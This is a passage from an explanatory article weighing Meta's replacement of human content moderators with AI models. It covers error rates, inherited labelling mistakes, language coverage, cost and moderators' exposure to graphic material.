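The most important unknown is how the people in the comparison worked. Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. It is unclear whether the 13 per cent figure comes from that comparison, or how long those reviewers had for each post. In the earlier example of 1,000 removals at 80 per cent precision, the hurried moderator left 200 errors and the careful one left 100. A model with 13 per cent fewer errors than the hurried moderator would leave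 174.

Giving the hurried moderator more time would be a bigger improvement than replacing them with that model. Meta's test may therefore support replacing human review as it has been done, without showing that models outperform people who have time to think. Meta could test that comparison by adding a third group, made up of moderators who have two minutes for each post and can see the full thread. Specialists would supply the correct answers without seeing anyone else's decision, and Meta would publish the results separately for each rule and language.

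### Learning from hurried decisions

According to Heise, Meta's models learned partly from human moderators' past decisions, including those on appeals. Whether the models also learned the moderators' mistakes depends on the kind of mistake.

Random errors, such as wrong clicks and lapses of attention, do limited damage because they tend to cancel out. If five moderators judge the same post, and each is right 80 per cent of the time independently of the others, the majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. A model that learns from thousands of similar posts can benefit in much the same way, and may become more accurate than the people who labelled them.

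Mistakes that moderators share don't cancel out in training data. If hurried moderators usually take a joking threat literally because they have no time to read the replies, most of the labels for such jokes will be wrong in the same way, and a model trained on them can learn to treat the words themselves as the violation. About 40 moderators misread the rule in the case of the Knin cartoon, so a model trained on their decisions would have about 40 examples of the same wrong answer.

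Testing won't reveal this if the test labels come from moderators who worked under the same pressure, because a model that reproduced their shared mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them. Some of the labels may also not be independent human judgements. If moderators saw a classifier's decision first, automation bias would carry some of the old classifier's mistakes into the new model's training data.

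Appeal decisions should make better training material because a second person has considered the disputed case, though both reviewers may have lacked the same context.

Withdrawing moderators also creates a problem over time, because slang, symbols and evasive tactics change and somebody has to label the new examples. TikTok said in its report for early 2024 that human moderators gave feedback that improved its software and added context and nuance. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that AI companies are replacing basic labellers with specialists. The specialists could produce better labels, though fewer of them, but only if they know the slang used in the places whose content they judge.

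A former annotator who spent 14 months training Meta's AI through an outsourcing firm told the Irish Examiner that the AI would not keep children safe from explicit material. She saw the training firsthand, but her testimony can't establish how the finished system performs.

### The case for replacement

For users, a language model should be compared with the moderator they would actually have got. Often that moderator had about 20 seconds, worked from memory and may have used a translation tool. In that time, a model can read a long thread and check every exception in the rulebook. It doesn't get tired late in a shift or worry about an accuracy score. If the platform supplies the context, a model could meet the time and information tests that distinguish real review from nominal review better than many moderators have.

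Models can also be more consistent, since a system given the same instructions will usually treat identical posts alike. A platform that finds a mistake can correct the instructions once instead of retraining thousands of people. But an undetected mistake spreads just as widely, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. Consistency is most useful when the platform checks the results and listens to appeals.

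Language coverage may be the best argument for replacing human moderators with automated systems. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. For someone whose language never had a moderator, even a mediocre model could be an improvement. But wider coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy. Leaked Meta documents showed that earlier software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time, according to Deeplinks' *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), an article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Language models may do far better, but Meta would have to publish error rates for each language to show that they do.

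Meta denies that it is replacing moderators to save money, although the Financial Times report put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Even if cost is the main motive, the models could be better than the moderators they replace. Some of the savings could pay for slower human review of the hardest cases.

Replacing moderators with models would also spare people from graphic material, even if the models were no more accurate than people, provided they were accurate enough. But the moderators who remain could each see more of it. If 100 of every 1,000 posts in a queue are graphic, and models decide 50 of those along with 800 ordinary posts, people are left with 150 posts, a third of them graphic. Total exposure halves, but a moderator working at the same pace sees more than three times as much graphic material in a shift. Platforms could prevent this by capping each person's exposure.
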